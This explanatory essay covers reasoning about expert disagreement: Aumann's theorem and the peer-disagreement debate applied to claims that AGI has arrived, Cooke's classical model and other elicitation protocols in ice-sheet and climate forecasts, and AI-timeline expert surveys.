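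People also search harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter accepts that the penalty deters murder, while an opponent looks for another explanation and may well find one. Kelly holds that how far evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival hypotheses a person knows about. For example, he says Darwin's theory weakened the case for a divine designer merely by being a plausible alternative. Two people can therefore be justified in drawing different conclusions from the same data, because one of them knows of more possible explanations.

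Each side of the AI debate finds many problems in the other's evidence and few in its own. The reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* defended the models and correctly pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Critics of the Astra launch had good reason to object that OpenAI compared scores from different harnesses. These flaws are real, whatever the critics hoped to find.

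Kelly doesn't think extra scrutiny of surprising results is unreasonable in itself, since scientists also spend more effort on anomalies than on observations their theories already explain. But he thinks people who know about this tendency should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured. That advice applies equally to people who have spent ten years collecting language models' failures or their successes.

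### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different information. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

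The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Ann and Ben commonly know contains the truth. If Ann's probability for the claim is commonly known to be 60%, it must be 60% whatever she could have observed within that set, so the claim's probability across the whole set is also 60%. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so his probability must equal hers.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann's paper shows. A ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and the claim is that it is in box 1 or box 4. It is actually in box 1. Ann learns only that it is in box 1 or 2, so she gives the claim 50%. Ben learns only that it is in box 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it a third. Each can work out the other's number. But Ben can't rule out box 3, and if the ball were there, Ann would have to allow for box 4 and wouldn't know Ben's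 number. If they announce their numbers, Ben first, he can infer from Ann's 50% that the ball isn't in box 3, and he moves to 50% as well.

Economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, explain the idea by saying that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. In the dispute over AGI, almost every condition for this fails:

- **The same claim.** Jensen Huang and ARC Prize define AGI so differently that they aren't giving probabilities to one proposition.
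- **The same priors.** The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with identical information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He added that this wasn't conclusive, since they may suspect each other of systematic bias.
- **Known opinions.** Hardly anyone in the argument has stated a probability. "AGI has arrived" could mean 60% or 99%.
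- **Trust.** Announcing a number makes it common knowledge only if the listeners believe that the speaker means it.

A stated probability can leave out how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people estimating the chance that a coin of unknown bias will next come up heads. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, should say two-thirds, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. Neither can tell how much evidence the other has, so each may give more weight to her own. If they have the same priors, they would eventually agree if they kept exchanging estimates. Aumann notes that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they differ because of their information, but not if their priors are "innate". This may partly explain why forecasters who debated AI for weeks barely changed their estimates.

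### Whether to give way to an equal

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and are equally careful. Aumann's theorem doesn't settle what a reasonable person should do when she finds that a peer has reached the opposite conclusion.

According to the equal weight view, an observer should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. If she is 70% confident in a claim and the peer is 30% confident, both should move to 50%. The usual example, from the philosopher David Christensen, is a restaurant bill that two friends split in their heads, one getting $43 a person and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should remain confident in their own answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a reason for discounting a peer has to be independent of the disagreement, so "she has had more wine than I have" is acceptable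 but "she got the wrong answer" isn't.

Defenders of the steadfast view think it can be reasonable to hold firm in a disagreement. Peter van Inwagen appeals to evidence that people can't share, such as an insight or an experience. Someone who has worked with Astra every day for three months has a feel for it that a chart doesn't convey. But a person who thinks Astra is overrated may have worked with it every day too. Private evidence justifies holding firm only if someone has a reason, beyond its being their own, to think it is better than the other person's.

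In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly makes a different objection to the equal weight view: averaging opinions gives no weight to the evidence behind them. If one person has judged that evidence well and the other badly, the view still requires both to move to the midpoint. It also seems to imply that a competent person who knows only her own opinion is automatically right to hold it, whether she has settled on 60%, 70% or 80%.

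Yet Kelly doesn't think an observer can ignore her peers. He describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof, shows it to several colleagues separately, and hears from each that it is wrong. He thinks she should become less confident, even though the proof is correct. His "total evidence view" counts both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it.

For the AGI dispute, this means that Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI is here, and their critics should each be somewhat less sure than their own arguments alone would make them, though they need not all settle at 50%. It is also hard to say who counts as a peer, because general intelligence involves language modeling, cognitive science and economics, and researchers in these fields know different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that when nobody can tell who is better placed to judge, people should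 probably treat the disagreement as one between peers.

### Money, reputation and access

Some disagreement has nothing to do with how people weigh evidence. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it, so Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, gains if people believe AGI has arrived. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* suggests he is just trying to sell the next generation of chips, and a headline in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, *Jensen Huang szerint megint itt van az AGI*, raises the same possibility.

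Sceptics also have interests at stake. Yann LeCun founded a company pursuing a different approach, and he would benefit if investors lost faith in language models. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and human abilities, so it would have less to do if the gap closed.

Reputation may matter at least as much as money. Marcus has argued for years that scaling won't lead to AGI, and Greg Brockman declared in April 2026 that the debate over text models was finished. Either man would be embarrassed to be wrong. But a public prediction can also make people more honest, because others can check it. Cotra withdrew her forecast for 2026 within two months, when a new model made it look too low.

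Access is also unequal. PCWPlus reports that a week after the release only subscribers could use ChatGPT-6. OpenAI's staff had worked with Astra before anyone else, and with a stronger internal model that outsiders can't run. Much of the evidence that people call shared therefore consists of published scores, and the people who have seen the most beyond those scores usually work for the companies with the most at stake. Outsiders can reasonably give these employees' testimony more weight because the employees know more, or less because they have something to sell.

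A motive affects how strongly a person's claim counts as evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim, because people can profit from saying something true. Suppose Huang would announce AGI with probability 0.95 if it had arrived, and with probability 0.8 if it hadn't. His announcement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so an observer who gave a 30% chance that AGI had arrived would move to 34%. The motive makes his announcement weak evidence for AGI, not evidence against it. If he had declined to announce it, against his own interest, the same observer should have dropped to about 10%.

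Interests and biases are only one of five things that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a novice check when choosing between experts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The others are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, and their past records. TechRadar used two of these against Huang, pointing to his interests and saying that he had been wrong before.

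When others can check a piece of evidence, the motive of the person who found it hardly matters. Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to believe in it. Any real flaw he found counted as much as it would have if an opponent of free will had found it. Likewise, OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness was accurate even though OpenAI stood to gain from the higher score.

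## Structured expert elicitation in sea-level and climate forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast of sea level in 2100 until 2100, but a city planning a flood barrier has to choose its height now. Its engineers need to know how likely the sea is to rise by half a metre, one metre or two. The largest source of uncertainty is the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which would raise the sea by about 65 metres if they melted completely. Scientists have measured ice loss across whole ice sheets only since 1992, and their models can't yet project it reliably. Glaciologists who know the same measurements disagree about what will happen.

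Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities, along with their reasons. Organisations use it when a decision is due, data are scarce and experts disagree, for example about earthquakes, volcanic eruptions or nuclear waste. It doesn't create knowledge, and Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, treat its results as a provisional summary of what experts know, for policymakers to use until better research arrives. They add that training and discussion can't help when nobody has the relevant expertise.

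### From a vague question to a probability

The organisers first turn the topic into quantities that someone could in principle measure. "Will the ice sheets collapse?" is too vague, because two experts can mean different things by "collapse". Decision analysts imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant, and they rewrite it if she would have to ask what it means. In a 2018 elicitation on ice sheets, the organisers asked how much a particular process in a particular ice sheet would change sea level by a particular year, compared with the average rate for 2000 to 2010. They also told the experts how much warming to assume, so that the answers reflected views about ice rather than about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Wording matters even when the quantity is clear. Knol and colleagues report that slight rephrasing has shifted answers by 4% to 15%.

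Practitioners cited by Knol and colleagues recommend a panel of at least six experts and see little benefit beyond 12. The choice of experts can change the result, so careful organisers select them by a rule. For an elicitation on air pollution by ultrafine particles, the organisers asked scientists who had published at least two papers on the subject to nominate experts, invited those with the most nominations, and took no more than one from any organisation. A balanced panel can still be hard to assemble. The organisers of an elicitation on genetically modified crops struggled to recruit regulators, who were busy and felt uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment.

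The experts then learn to express uncertainty as numbers. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, and they tend to settle on a first guess and adjust it too little. To counter this, organisers ask for extreme values before the middle one, or ask for a reason the answer might be wrong. They usually include practice questions.

Each expert then answers alone and writes down her reasons. Answering alone prevents a famous or forceful colleague from influencing everyone's first answer, and the reasons help the organisers interpret an answer that is far from the rest. In many protocols, the experts then see one another's answers and discuss them.

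Discussion can reveal that experts disagree because one of them misunderstood a question. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, questioned three specialists in motor neurone disease. One gave very different answers from the others on four of ten questions, the four that asked for patients per 100,000 instead of percentages. After the three talked, their answers moved closer together. Averaging the original answers would have kept the apparent misunderstanding in the result.

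Finally, the experts revise their answers, and the organisers combine them or publish them side by side. The process takes money and time. The two-day meeting on ultrafine particles, which covered two elicitations with 12 experts, cost about €20,000, not counting time for preparation and analysis.

### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The best-known protocols share most of these steps but differ in how the experts interact and who produces the final number.

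Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the mid-twentieth century. The experts usually never meet. A facilitator collects their answers and reasons, circulates them anonymously, and repeats this until the answers settle. Anonymity makes people rely on arguments rather than reputation. Traditional Delphi aims for consensus, but Knol and colleagues warn that disagreement may itself be important information.

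SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together. They disclose their interests and evidence, then privately give a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's numbers, and the group discusses the curves and settles on one. Because the experts may be unable to agree among themselves, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert who won't change her own view can still accept that this observer would be less sure than she is.

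IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts estimate privately, see one another's answers without names, discuss them, and then estimate privately again. The organisers combine the second set of answers, usually as a simple average, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, published his classical model in 1991. It includes seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't, and it gives more weight to experts who do well on them.

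| Protocol | Contact between experts | Who produces the final distribution | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, in rounds | The panel, as answers settle | Tries to reduce it |
| SHELF | Face to face | The panel, by agreement | Resolves it in discussion |
| IDEA | Anonymous answers, then discussion | The organisers, usually by averaging | Keeps what remains after discussion |
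| Cooke's classical model | Not required | The organisers, by weighted average | Favours experts with better scores |

Organisers can also combine these methods. Some add seed questions to Delphi or IDEA, and a panel that uses Cooke's weights can hold a discussion first.

### How Cooke's model scores an expert

According to Resources' *Iceman Cometh*, Cooke treats an expert as a statistical hypothesis that data can test. For each question, the expert gives three estimates, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These estimates create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

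Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Suppose there are N seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in each bin. Then

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty bin contributes zero. T is zero if the shares match the expert's probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If her probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large T gets by luck alone. Her calibration score is the chance of getting a T at least as large as hers:

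calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

With 20 seed questions, a perfect match would have one true value in the lowest bin, nine in each of the two middle bins and one in the highest.

| True values in the four bins | True values outside the 90% ranges | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-9-9-1 | 2 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-8-8-2 | 4 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3-7-7-3 | 6 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4-6-6-4 | 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
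| 5-5-5-5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0-10-10-0 | 0 of 20 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

In the 5-5-5-5 row, half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. T is 40 × (0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)), or 20.4, and chance alone would produce a value that large about once in 7,000 tries. The expert in the last row made her ranges too wide, which lowers her score much less.

The number of questions also affects the score. If an expert with a 3-7-7-3 pattern kept the same proportions over 40 questions, her score would fall from 0.10 to about 0.006, because a longer record is stronger evidence of poor calibration. Scores from panels that answered different numbers of questions are therefore not comparable.

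An expert could get a good calibration score by giving extremely wide ranges, so Cooke also measures how much her answers narrow things down. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's points and the true value, and add 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that the expert's four bins cover, then

information score = average over the questions of [0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)]

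An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. Three invented experts answered 20 seed questions. For simplicity, the interval runs from 0 to 100 for every question, and each expert's ranges always have the same width.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% points | True values | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20, 50, 80 | 2-8-8-2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.140 | 71% |
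| Moderate | 30, 50, 70 | 3-7-7-3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.058 | 29% |
| Confident | 40, 50, 60 | 5-5-5-5 | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0002 | Less than 0.1% |

The confident expert's answers are five times as informative as the cautious expert's, but her calibration score is more than 4,000 times lower. Differences in information mostly matter when experts have similar calibration.

The organisers can also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight. They usually try different cut-offs, score the combined answer on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keep the cut-off with the best score. This often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight.

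### The ice-sheet panels

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, applied Cooke's method to the ice sheets. They invited 26 leading experts in 2010, and 14 answered. In 2012, 13 of the 14 answered the same eleven main questions again without seeing their earlier answers. The questions covered Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica separately because different processes threaten each.

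The experts estimated how fast each ice sheet would be adding to the sea in 2100. With performance weights, the combined median was 5.4 millimetres a year, with a 5% chance of at least 17.6. To get the ice sheets' total contribution, Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would rise linearly from the recent 0.9 millimetres a year. This gave a median of 29 centimetres between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 centimetres. The median was substantially higher than the estimate in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). When they added melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, the range for total sea-level rise was 33 to 132 centimetres.

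The combined distributions from 2010 and 2012 were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.988, even though some experts said they had changed their minds. This shows that the panel's combined judgment was stable, but it doesn't show that the judgment was right. The main change was in the upper limit for West Antarctica, which rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year while the central estimate hardly moved, as more experts came to think that part of the ice sheet might become unstable this century.

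Bamber and Aspinall also asked whether the recent ice loss was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the average probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. The panel as a whole therefore leaned towards a trend only with equal weights.

Those weights depended on only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall wrote that more would have been better. It is hard to tell good experts from bad ones with so few. An expert with one true value in each bin would have scored 0.25 even though half of her 90% ranges missed the true value. With the same proportions over 20 questions, she would have scored 0.0001.

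For a larger study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two identical two-day workshops in 2018, one in the United States with 13 experts and one in Britain with nine. According to Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, the 22 experts first answered 16 seed questions from glaciology. They then gave ranges for 72 quantities, covering three processes (snow accumulation, surface melt and the discharge of ice into the sea) in each of three ice sheets, at two levels of warming and four dates between 2050 and 2300.

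| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With glaciers and thermal expansion included, the 95th percentile for 5°C of warming exceeded two metres, more than twice the highest value for 2100 in the IPCC's 2013 report. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. The experts had become more pessimistic about the worst case since 2012. The panel in the earlier study expected about 3.5°C of warming, and its 95th percentile was 84 centimetres. The new panel gave almost the same figure for only 2°C.

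The experts in the 2018 workshops also estimated the correlations between ice sheets, which Bamber and Aspinall had chosen themselves in the first study. One question was how likely surface melt in Greenland was to exceed its 95th percentile if discharge had exceeded its own. If the two were unrelated, the answer would be 5%, and both would exceed their 95th percentiles together once in 400 cases. At 50%, this would happen once in 40 cases. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%, which matters most to people who design flood defences for rare events.

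The experts also ranked the processes behind their uncertainty. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, used the rankings to work out what scientists most need to learn. The main sources of uncertainty for this century were surface melting in Greenland and the floating ice shelves that hold back the West Antarctic ice. For the next century, under 5°C of warming, the main source was the flow of ice in East Antarctica. Glaciologists who disagree about the total can use such a list to find observations that would bring their estimates closer together.

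### Averaging experts who disagree

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015), de Vries and van de Wal objected that Bamber and Aspinall's 2013 paper hardly discussed the strong disagreement among its experts. They reanalysed the same data with a method meant to account for the level of consensus and be less sensitive to outliers. Their upper estimate for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise was 53 centimetres, compared with Bamber and Aspinall's 84.

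A gap of 31 centimetres could change the design of a sea wall, and it came entirely from the way the two teams combined the same answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 centimetres, with a 90% range of 5 to 15, and another expects 80, with a range of 60 to 100. There are two common ways to average them:

- **Average the probabilities.** For each possible rise, take the mean of the probabilities that the two experts give it. The combined 90% range runs from about 6 to 98 centimetres, with little probability in the middle.
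- **Average the points.** Take the mean of the two 5% points, the two medians and the two 95% points. The combined median is 45 centimetres, and the 90% range is 32.5 to 57.5.

The second method gives a tidy range that both experts consider almost impossible. Cooke's model averages probabilities, using the weights from the seed questions.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that the Dutch method amounts to averaging the points. They proved that this equals taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, so one expert who thinks an outcome very unlikely can nearly cancel another who thinks it likely. They then tested the method on the seed questions of 33 professional panels, and a standard 5% test of statistical accuracy would have rejected it in 18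 of them.

They also corrected a factual error. De Vries and van de Wal had written that Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts by their own ratings of their expertise and confidence, but the weights came from the seed questions. The confusion is understandable because the supplement to the 2013 paper plotted a version weighted by self-ratings next to the others, according to Resources' *Quantifying Uncertainty on Thin Ice*.

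The reply is convincing about averaging points, but less so about the original complaint that a single upper figure hides how far apart the experts are. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that "level of consensus" had no definition and that the equal-weight results already show how much the experts' judgments vary. But a reader who sees only "84 centimetres" can't tell whether most of the panel or only a few experts found such a rise conceivable. Publishing each expert's range, as the 2013 supplement did, shows this better than any pooling rule.

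The three authors accept that when experts form two schools of thought with ranges that don't overlap, the cause may be an ambiguous question or a difference in what the experts know. The organisers should then go back to the panel before combining their ranges. The three authors say this didn't happen in their study.

De Vries and van de Wal also objected that the results depended on the shape of the curve that Bamber and Aspinall fitted through each set of three points. The reply conceded that other choices were possible. Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments*, show how much this kind of choice can matter. They took a published range of 12.8 to 61.9 centimetres for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100. The source hadn't specified how the probability was spread within that range, and they fitted a simple ice-sheet model to three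 interpretations of it.

| Reading of the same range | 95th percentile for Antarctica in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 59 cm |
| Bell curve | 55 cm |
| Curve that leans towards low values | 48 cm |

An expert who gives only a lowest and a highest value therefore leaves a decision to whoever analyses her answer.

### Climate sensitivity, without an average

Other researchers have chosen not to combine experts' answers. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, each of whom gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Morgan and Keith showed the distributions side by side.

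Nearly all of the ranges overlapped, and most of the experts' best estimates were between 2 and 4°C. One expert expected a few tenths of a degree and was very confident about it. Averaging the estimates would have moved the result slightly towards his and hidden the split between one firm dissenter and a broad majority. On other questions about the climate, the experts disagreed more than official summaries suggested.

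Morgan and Keith also asked the experts what research could achieve. The experts thought it would be valuable, but their answers led Morgan and Keith to conclude that research was unlikely to reduce the overall uncertainty dramatically within a few decades. The experts also allowed that a large research programme might leave them less certain, by revealing processes nobody had considered.

In 2010 Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan, Keith and a colleague published a similar set of interviews with 14 climate scientists. The researchers asked how much the world would warm under each of three paths for the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences would trap. Even for a moderate path to 2050, the experts' median estimates ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C above the 2000 level. Some of the interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of an expert's probability, didn't overlap.

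Ten of the 14 experts thought climate sensitivity was more likely to exceed 4.5°C than the IPCC's assessment implied. They put the chance above 17%, the figure Zickfeld and her colleagues inferred from the IPCC's statement that the value was "likely" to lie between 2 and 4.5°C.

All 14 experts named the way clouds respond to warming as the main source of their uncertainty, but they disagreed about the importance of other processes. Most expected 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. That may have been a little too pessimistic, since the IPCC's 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C.

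Experts can therefore disagree about a number but agree about which unknown matters most. Combining their forecasts into a single curve would hide that agreement. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall still needs one number, and she will average the experts' ranges herself if she is given only the ranges.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke's supporters rely mainly on cross-validation. Researchers take the seed questions from a past panel, calculate the experts' weights from some of them, and check how well the weighted answer does on the rest. They repeat this for every way of splitting the questions. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 panels and found that performance weights usually beat equal weights. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke regard this as ample proof.

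The evidence has weaknesses. Eggstaff and colleagues compared the two methods by Cooke's combined score, which the weights are designed to maximise. Critics have pointed out that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so experts may be able to raise their average score by stating something other than what they believe. The statistician Robert Clemen found in 2008 that Cooke's method gave more informative but less well calibrated answers than equal weights, and another comparison found the two methods about equal.

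Williams and colleagues used proper scoring rules and compared Cooke's method with SHELF. Their three specialists answered ten seed questions individually and then as a group. For each question, Williams and colleagues calculated Cooke's weights from the other nine.

| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
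|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Cooke's weights gave much better central estimates than equal weights, but the two methods scored about the same on the other two measures. SHELF did best on two of the three measures, though some of its advantage may come from the experts having already answered the same questions before the group meeting. With three experts and ten questions, any of these differences could be due to chance.

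The study also shows that the weights can depend heavily on which questions are included. Cooke's method gave the three experts weights of 0%, 52% and 48%. Without the four questions that asked for patients per 100,000, the weights would have been 45%, 26% and 29%.

A high score on seed questions doesn't guarantee expertise on other questions. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, asked eight steel experts nine seed questions and gave them weights from less than 0.1% to 29.9%. The expert with the highest weight said that less than half of America's pig iron went into one type of furnace, while the other seven correctly said that most of it did. The combined answer was almost flat. Dong and colleagues suggest separate weights for separate areas of knowledge, which would require more seed questions for each area.

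#### Seed questions that share a surprise

In October 2026 Calleo raised a more basic problem with the calibration score, which assumes that the seed questions are independent. Organisers usually choose questions close to the subject, and these often depend on the same events. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in eight different regions. If attacks rose around the world that year, an expert who hadn't foreseen it would have missed many questions at once, and the formula would count these as separate mistakes.

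In Calleo's simulations, the classical score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected 5%. The rate was highest among those who knew little about the particular questions, because a shared surprise affected all their answers.

The correction replaces the number of seed questions with an effective number:

effective number = N ÷ design effect

The design effect is 1 for independent questions and grows as they become more alike. If it is 2, then 20 questions give as much information as ten independent ones. An expert with a 4-6-6-4 pattern would then score about 0.10 instead of 0.006, and so pass the usual 5% test instead of failing it. An expert with a 5-5-5-5 pattern would score about 0.017 instead of 0.0001 and still fail. Adding similar questions eventually stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set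 gives no more information than about 15 independent questions.

Calleo also recalculated 45 published studies with 453 experts under assumed design effects. Under the classical score, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, compared with 53% under a design effect of 2. Some of the experts whom Cooke's method had marked as badly calibrated may therefore have been unlucky. With the same design effect, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 44% of the studies, but the expert with the most weight changed in only 9%.

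Correcting the score also didn't improve the forecasts. Calleo simulated expert panels and tested their combined answers on new questions. Cooke's weights without a cut-off beat equal weights by 13% to 19%, but weights with the usual optimised cut-off gained little or nothing. The corrected versions did about as well as the classical ones or slightly worse. The classical method scores every expert too low, but most of the experts who deserve the lowest scores still get them.

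These results weaken some of the evidence from cross-validation. If a researcher splits related questions at random, the same surprise can affect both halves. The weights then favour experts who happened to guess right about that surprise, and the same lucky guess raises their scores in the test half. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same half. Until somebody repeats the large cross-validation studies that way, the case for performance weights is reasonable but weaker than its supporters suggest. The simulations are also a reason for organisers to avoid the strict cut-off, which puts nearly all the weight on one or two people.

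Cross-validation cannot show that skill at seed questions carries over to events without precedent. A glaciologist who gave excellent ranges for last decade's ice loss has shown that she knows how uncertain she is about processes already observed. She may be no better than her colleagues at judging whether West Antarctica will cross a threshold that nobody has seen it cross. A panel that estimates when AI will match humans has the same problem.

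## Structured elicitation applied to AI forecasts

Since at least 2009, researchers have been asking AI experts when machines will match people, mostly with questionnaires rather than the full protocols that expert panels on ice sheets use. Newer projects, which borrow more from structured elicitation, have made the disagreement much easier to measure but have so far done little to reduce it.

### Every task or every occupation

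In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 the same about every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the results with those of two earlier surveys.

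| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These are the years in which the average of the researchers' probabilities reaches 50%, which may not be the years the median researcher gave. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three pairs of dates and probabilities each person supplied, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

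An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to forecast the automation of four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in the abstract.

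Another change of wording halved the expected wait for machines that can do every task. Half of the respondents gave their probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The other half gave the number of years until their probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which put the 50% point 17 years away. The combined forecast had moved by less than that 17-year difference, 13 years, since the previous survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out.

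The same survey can support a date of about 2040 or 2116, depending on the question. Two experts whose forecasts appear decades apart in the news may have answered different questions.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

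LEAP panellists get a new survey every month and spend a median of 44 minutes on it. They give probabilities, or a middle estimate with a range, and write down their reasons. Most questions have answers that can be checked later, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. Like the protocols used for ice sheets, LEAP has a carefully chosen panel, precise questions and written reasons. But its panellists don't meet to discuss and revise their answers. The headline figures are mostly medians, which give panellists with good records no more weight than those with poor ones.

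Murphy and colleagues used the answers to measure how much of the spread in forecasts comes from experts disagreeing with each other:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another thinks 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 100. The two estimates are each 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, a standard deviation of about 14 points.

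Across the LEAP questions that allowed this calculation, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. If the experts came to agree completely but stayed equally unsure, the standard deviation would still be 70% of what it was (the square root of 0.49 is 0.7). Discussion that only brought experts into agreement would therefore leave policymakers with most of their uncertainty.

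The experts still disagree widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people had solved one. The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. The institute compared the four kinds of expert in pairs on many questions and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than the 20 or so that chance would produce.

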